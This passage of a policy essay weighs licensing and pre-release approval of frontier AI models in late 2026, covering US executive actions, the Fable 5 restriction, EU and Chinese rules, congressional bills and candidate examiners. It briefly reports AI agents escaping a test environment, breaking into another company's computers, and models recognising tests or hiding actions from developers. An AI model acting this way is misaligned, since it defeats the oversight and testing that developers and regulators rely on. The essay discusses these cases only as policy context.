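Meta lost that control over its LLaMA model in February 2023. It had offered the weights only to researchers who applied, but within a week people had posted them on several websites. In March, researchers at Stanford University used LLaMA to build Alpaca, an imitation of ChatGPT, for less than $600. Anderljung and colleagues describe how the researchers took Alpaca offline because of concerns about cost and safety, but the code and instructions for rebuilding it stayed public. Later research found that such imitations didn't really match the original. But if LLaMA had been dangerous, an order to Meta would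 not have affected people who already had copies.

The agency should therefore treat publishing a model's weights as a separate, final step, allowed only after a long period of online use. It couldn't judge the risks of publication from online use alone, because online users can't alter the weights. It would also need to give copies of the model to skilled testers and have them remove the safeguards and assess how much harm the altered model could do.

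### The case against copying drug approval

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined these ideas in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). Their main objection is that approval works where there are "large samples and well-defined risks", which AI lacks. A drug company can give the same molecule to thousands of patients and count how many develop heart problems. Frontier models are few and differ from one another, and some of the feared harms have never happened. The product is also hard to define, because developers and customers keep changing it.

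*Certified Safe* replies that developers could collect a lot of data quickly by testing models in a closed environment. This is only a partial answer, because a model may recognise that it is being tested, and OpenAI's agents got out of an environment that was supposed to be closed. A more convincing reply is that an agency may not need exact probabilities if it can hold developers to the British nuclear rule of reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable. However, nuclear operators understand their risks far better than AI developers do.

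Carpenter and Ezell also warn of the "Lucretius problem", in which regulators assume that no future harm will be much worse than past ones. An AI agency that wrote its requirements after the break-ins of 2026 might concentrate on hacking and overlook something worse. *Certified Safe* proposes asking the public and other government agencies what the list has missed, but concedes that nobody yet has a reliable way to make such a list complete.

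Two questions are whether an agency could trust the developer's data and whether it could keep up if there were many developers. Secret repeat tests would help with the first problem. On the second, *Certified Safe* argues that only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model. This argument is good for the most advanced models but weaker for the cheaper models that will match them a few years later.

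Carpenter and Ezell also see advantages in approval. A regulator usually demands stronger evidence than a company would ask of itself, so companies do more testing. Drug companies also have a strong reason to behave well, because their profits depend on getting the next drug approved. *Certified Safe* expects the same incentive to work for AI, since every frontier model is soon out of date and its developer will need approval for the next one. Boeing needs approval for a new design much less often, which may partly explain why it was willing to mislead the FAA.

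This incentive is weakest in the highest-stakes cases. A company that believed its next model would put it permanently ahead would care much less about future approvals and would be strongly tempted to use the model in secret. The agency could then no longer rely on threatening to refuse a later model. It would need inspectors who could check for themselves which models were running on the company's servers.

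## Approval rules for AI in law and in current proposals

China already requires many AI services to go through a government review before the public can use them. The United States and the European Union don't require approval before a developer releases a frontier model, though officials in both can take one off the market. The table compares the rules in force in early December 2026. It includes the American government's restriction of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June, which critics say amounts to licensing.

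| | What triggers a review | Who examines | What the developer must show | Who can stop a release | If time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2 June | Advanced hacking ability, if the developer volunteers | National Security Agency and other agencies | Secret | Nobody, under this order | The developer can release |
| Restriction of Fable 5 | A letter from the Commerce Department | Commerce Department | No published standard | Commerce Department | No deadline |
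| White House accord | The company's own promise | Internal and external auditors | No legal standard | Only the company | No deadline |
| California (New York and Illinois are similar) | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | The developer, which reports to the state | That it follows its published safety plan | Nobody in advance | No deadline |
| European Union | More than 10²⁵ operations in training | The developer, and the European Commission if it chooses | That it has assessed and reduced serious risks | European Commission | The developer can release without waiting |
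| China | A public service that could influence opinion | Internet regulator | Acceptable content, lawful data and secure systems | Internet regulator | The service keeps waiting |

### A voluntary order and a sudden shutdown

President Trump signed the American order on 2 June 2026. Less than two weeks earlier, he had postponed signing a similar policy because he worried it could weaken the country's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). Under the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the National Security Agency, the country's electronic intelligence agency, uses secret tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing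 it to other trusted partners.

The tests cover only hacking, so a model that gave excellent help with biological weapons but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. The order also states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or any other requirement to get permission before release. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, still calls it the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before deployment.

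Officials finished the detailed testing framework by the beginning of August. It was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders couldn't tell what standard a model had to meet. Neither the government nor the developers have to publish the results or disclose who took part. A column in Semafor, *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, defends the secrecy, arguing that there isn't much of a standard to hide yet and that the tests mainly serve to give the government a head start on new hacking capabilities. That is a reasonable aim for an intelligence agency, but it means a developer's participation is no evidence that its model is safe.

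BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reported that some people in the industry feared from the start that a voluntary system would become mandatory. Ten days later, they had a reason to think so. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a version of its powerful Mythos 5 model with extra safeguards for public use. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. TechCentral reported that, by Anthropic's account, the researchers only asked Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. The model identified the flaws and in one case wrote code to exploit them.

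On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter requiring it to get permission before any foreign national could use either model, according to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. The requirement applied even inside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everyone.

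The department used its power to license exports, which Congress created mainly with physical goods in mind. Harvard Law Review notes that nobody has settled whether a company exports anything when its AI model answers a question from someone abroad. The June order's statement against licensing did not prevent this use of the power, because the statement limits only what officials may do under that part of the order.

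Commerce let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as writing that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Around the same time, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 approved organisations. According to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, the list was secret and organisations could not apply to join it.

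Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concluded that developers now need the government's permission to release a frontier model. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get permission. He predicted that officials would refuse every general release until they had a standard. They cleared Fable 5 within days, so his prediction was too pessimistic, but they did not publish a standard.

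The FAA and a manufacturer agree on the requirements and tests before the work starts. Anthropic, by contrast, learned only after release that its model had failed, and then negotiated what would count as passing.

Anthropic objected that a "narrow potential jailbreak" did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users, and said the government should be able to block unsafe models only through a fair and transparent process set out in law. It also argued that less capable models from other companies could do the same things, but officials had no agreed way to judge how much this mattered.

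The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has since drafted a rating scale for jailbreaks, described in Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. The scale gives a jailbreak zero to three points on each of four criteria: how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic was right about the other models, the Fable 5 jailbreak would score zero on the first criterion.

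A regulator should be careful with that score because the same jailbreak will get a lower rating as freely available models improve, even though the attacks it makes possible are just as harmful. The forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the draft before then.

The accord that six technology executives signed with Trump in September is much weaker than the power Commerce used in June, because a company that ignored its auditor's warning would break its promise without breaking the law. The signatories lead OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chip maker Nvidia. AP reported that Trump has encouraged them to practise "self-policing".

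### States, Europe and China

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. The state doesn't approve the plan and can't hold a model back, but its attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, about a million times that amount, in its funding round before the June shutdown. Ziosi describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own practices while giving government bodies the means to check what they claim. The published plans may matter more than the fines, since courts and legislators can use them to judge what a careful developer would have done.

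The EU's threshold is a tenth of California's. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce any serious risks and protect the model against theft, but doesn't need permission to release the model.

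Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself and ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, a much more serious threat than California's. These powers work more like an airworthiness directive than a type certificate, because officials can act when they find a danger but don't have to look for one before release.

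China's rules, in force since 2023, come closest to approval before use. They cover AI services that could influence public opinion, which includes most public chatbots. The provider must complete a security assessment and file with the internet regulator before launch. A 2024 technical standard sets pass marks. For example, a model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer.

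Many of the questions a model must refuse concern politics or social stability, so a model could pass and still be able to hack into a bank. The 2023 rules also leave out systems a company uses only internally. China's newer AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 is broader, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports that it has a section on managing the risks of AI agents. China's example shows that a government can require a review before release without stopping its AI industry from growing, but it is weak evidence that such a review prevents the dangers people fear from frontier models.

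### What Congress might require

Members of Congress have introduced three of the plans in the next table as bills. The Senate draft had no published text in mid-September, and Representative Pramila Jayapal's charter plan is an outline.

| | What triggers a review | Who examines | What the developer must show | Who can stop a release | If time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act (introduced) | First release, or release after a major change | National Security Agency | What the model could add to cyber, chemical, biological or radiological attacks | The government, through the agency's recommendations | The developer can release |
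| FRONTIER Act (introduced) | Being a frontier developer | Independent auditors | That it has taken the required safety steps | Commerce secretary, in an emergency | No approval to wait for |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (introduced) | Advanced AI development | A new federal agency | Not applicable to superintelligence, which it bans | Congress, through the ban itself | The pause lasts until the agency exists |
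| Senate draft (no published text in September) | The most advanced capabilities | Still in dispute | That its design aims to prevent catastrophe | The government, subject to the courts | Not public |
| National AI Charter Act (outline) | Being an AI company, or releasing a high-risk system | Government testing facilities | That the system is safe in isolated tests | Federal officials | No release without approval |

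The three introduced bills lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Democrats will then control both houses. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) put the Democratic majorities at no less than 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Neither reaches the two-thirds that Congress needs to override a presidential veto.

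The American AI Security Act is the introduced bill closest to ordinary pre-deployment approval. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it in the House on 10 November, according to MeriTalk. A developer would give the NSA the model, along with information about its training, safety tests and planned use. The agency would have 30 days to examine the submission and could take another 30. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before releasing the model.

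The NSA is a sensible choice for judging hacking ability, but the bill's list of dangers doesn't include loss of control. An examiner could therefore approve a model that was bad at helping with attacks even if it was good at hiding its own actions from its developer. The bill also lets the developer go ahead if the government misses its deadline, so if there are too few examiners, models submitted in the busiest months might be examined the least.

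Sixty days is a long time for AI developers because, as Ball points out, they recover much of a model's cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up. Suppose a model would earn $1 billion a month for six months until a better one replaces it. If only this model has to wait 60 days, its developer loses about $2 billion of the $6 billion. But if the competitor's next model also has to wait 60 days, the first model's six months on sale only start later. A review that applies to everyone therefore costs each company much less than a sudden restriction on one company would, although the public still waits for the benefits.

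Updates are a bigger problem because a developer that made a major change every month would always be under a 30-day review. The definition of a major change could therefore matter as much as the review deadline.

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in June. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill would require independent audits and continuing safety assessments, and would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". This power would cover development and internal use as well as release, so under the bill the secretary could have acted on OpenAI's agents while they were still in testing. But that standard is high, and the break-in at Hugging Face might not have met it.

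Lori Trahan, the Democrat who worked on the bill with Obernolte, is now rewriting it. Lau and colleagues cite a report that her version would override only state laws that are less strict and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, so the bill may lose its bipartisan support as it gets stronger.

Senate Republican leader John Thune, Republican Senator Ted Cruz and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models. Developers could challenge a decision in federal court (Stan, 2026, *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*). The draft would also require developers to design models with the aim of preventing catastrophe, and would override state AI laws. The negotiators disagreed about who should test the models. Klobuchar wanted to require developers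 to work with government experts.

Jayapal would regulate the companies as well as their models. Under her plan, any AI company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress and have to renew it every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). A new authority would charter smaller companies. Executives would certify every three months, under penalty of perjury, that they were meeting the rules, and federal inspectors could order a system shut down.

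A certificate signed under penalty of perjury would make it harder for a chief executive to claim ignorance, as chief executives have done after many corporate disasters. But the plan also includes union seats on boards, limits on owning other businesses and a tax on certain uses of data. These may be good policies, but they would give opponents many more reasons to reject the safety rules. The outline doesn't define "AI company".

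The proposal that goes furthest is a bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, which would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress created an agency to protect the public. Its definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without permission and to keep running when a person tries to shut it down. OpenAI's agents had already broken into another company's computers, so the definition could cover existing models if a model has to meet only some of these criteria rather than all of them.

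### Who would do the examining

Most of these plans assume that somebody can examine a frontier model competently and honestly. The main candidates have different weaknesses.

| Examiner | Independence | Expertise | Who pays | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency | Free of the developers, exposed to politicians | Hard to hire | Taxpayers, or fees set by law | A legal right, if Congress grants it |
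| Industry-funded standards body | Depends on its board and funding | Can offer higher salaries | Developers | Voluntary at first, then a condition of sale |
| Licensed private evaluators | Weak if developers choose them | Some already do this work | Developers, unless the law provides another source | By contract, unless the law guarantees it |
| Examiners inside companies | At risk from close daily contact | Learn one company's systems well | Depends on the scheme | The best, if they can see everything |

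Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes rules for AI modelled on the FAA's. Every model trained with more than a certain amount of computation would be tested for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse the model's release. Either a government agency or private organisations that it authorises could run the tests, so the plan is less purely governmental than the comparison with the FAA suggests.

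As chief executive of Anthropic, Amodei has a commercial interest in the proposal. His company filed for a public share offering in June, and a predictable law would reduce the risk of another sudden shutdown, which would frighten investors. The law might also do more harm to competitors that have spent less on safety. These interests don't make the proposal wrong, since a company that wanted only to avoid regulation would be unlikely to ask for an agency that could block its products.

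A government agency would have trouble finding staff, because experts are unlikely to leave well-paid jobs for an agency that politicians can stop from working. The June order shared testing among security agencies rather than giving the main role to the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, according to Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Ball wrote in June that officials had dismissed the centre's new head within days, and that its staff had reportedly been under orders to stop work for much of the spring's crisis over Mythos. The centre, now under a new name, has since helped write guidance on AI incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

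Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wants an industry-funded body instead. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. Once the tests proved reliable, models would have to pass them to be sold in the United States. Independent technical experts would hold most of the seats on the board.

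The chief executives of Microsoft and OpenAI quickly supported the idea, and Elon Musk of xAI called it a good starting point. Google would benefit from a single American test that replaced sudden government orders and also bound developers who give their models away. When companies agree on who should regulate them, outsiders should look closely at how much control the companies would keep. OpenAI had published its own plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), on the day Trump signed his order. Khan (2026) notes in a provision-by-provision critique, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, that Sam Altman met congressional leaders the same week.

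The Council on Foreign Relations article *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares industry funding to banks paying credit-rating agencies to rate their products before the 2008 financial crisis. The agencies gave high ratings to many investments that later collapsed. The article recommends that the writing of safety standards be funded only from outside the industry, while developers could help pay for shared testing equipment. It also warns that, unlike FINRA, a body with early access to every company's models would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

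Ball prefers a network of private organisations that check whether companies' claims are true. Ball's *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* names METR, Apollo Research and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) as early examples, and such organisations already have some of the necessary skills. Brundage et al. (2026), an AVERI paper, argues that outsiders currently lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' claims about safety and security are accurate.

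The proposers also have interests in the outcome. Ball now works for OpenAI, though he wrote the article before joining. AVERI supports compulsory audits for all frontier developers, which would increase demand for work like its own. Gottheimer objects that outside testers don't have the capacity or the security clearances to replace government reviews.

An evaluator's independence depends heavily on how it is paid. Suppose an evaluator earns a quarter of its income from each of four developers that choose their own evaluators. If it gives one developer a bad report and loses the contract, its income falls by 25%. If all four developers instead pay into a common fund and the government assigns the evaluators, a bad report doesn't reduce its income. Without such a fund, private evaluators could have the same conflict of interest as the Boeing employees who made findings for the FAA.

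Examiners based inside the companies can see what staff do throughout the year, which a visitor who sees only finished tests can miss. Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily agreed to host such examiners. The companies gain credibility and a possible argument that they don't need a law, and they can still end the arrangement. NRC inspectors based at nuclear plants can report to an agency that can shut the plant, and the NRC has traditionally moved them to another site within seven years to keep them from becoming too friendly with the staff.

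Changing the institution won't create more experts. Ziosi's report on California's law lists one contributor who has since moved to OpenAI, one to Anthropic and one to the state office that receives incident reports. A country with so few specialists can't keep examiners and developers entirely separate, but it could make examiners wait a year or two before joining a company whose models they had judged.

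### Political objections to licensing

Ball's main objection is that licensing gives one body too much power over a technology that people use for almost everything. He argues that no agency could understand all the risks of a general-purpose model, and that both the industry and its opponents would pressure the agency to serve their own interests. He also worries about a future in which only governments and a few big companies can use the best models. OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 unnamed organisations was a small example of such restricted access.

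This is a strong argument against an agency that can refuse a model for any reason. It is weaker against Amodei's version, where the agency could consider only four dangers and would have no say over a model's political opinions. The Fable 5 case also weakens the assumption that a country without a licensing law has no licensing, since the Commerce Department exercised that power without such a law and with fewer limits than a good one would set. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* concedes that a law can't stop a future government from acting outside it, but argues that companies and courts would at least have a clear standard to enforce.

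Critics also say that licensing protects large companies from new competitors. A $10 million review would add 1% to the cost of a $1 billion training run but double the cost of a $10 million one. Hassabis would exempt start-ups and academic systems for this reason. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that the law cover large developers rather than particular models, which would also exempt small companies. These exemptions answer most of the complaint about cost, but they would miss a small company with a dangerous model.

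Large companies could still gain an advantage by helping to write the tests. A developer that works mainly on closed models might favour a requirement that no open model could meet, such as the ability to switch off every copy. The danger might justify that requirement, but the examiner should have to make that case publicly.

Foreign developers are harder to regulate. Hassabis would apply his tests to every frontier model sold in the United States, including foreign ones, but TechCentral points out that he doesn't explain how an American body would make Chinese companies submit theirs. The United States could keep an unapproved service off American cloud computers, but it couldn't stop people from downloading published weights, and the Chinese developer Zhipu has published the weights of its latest model. A separate bill from Gottheimer would ban Chinese open-weight models only from government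 devices.

If foreign models are nearly as capable, an American review would delay American companies without removing the danger. A review would do more good while American models are clearly ahead, because the most dangerous abilities would appear first in models the examiner could inspect. Even a few months' warning would give hospitals and banks time to fix their software. Foreign competition is therefore a stronger argument for short reviews and agreements with other countries than for no review.

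The last worry is favouritism. In March the Pentagon moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a contract dispute, and the company sued. Three months later another department restricted Anthropic's models. This could look like retaliation, but the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 Sol. Even Ball told reporters that he couldn't tell whether officials were targeting Anthropic or were just extremely worried about security. The Cato Institute wants the government to publish its reasons for any restriction and let companies appeal.

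Publishing the reasons for each decision would help, but the NSA's tests are secret, and a company can't show that its test was harder than a competitor's if neither company may see the questions. A judge with a security clearance could compare the tests, but would have to rule within weeks because few customers will still want the model after a year.
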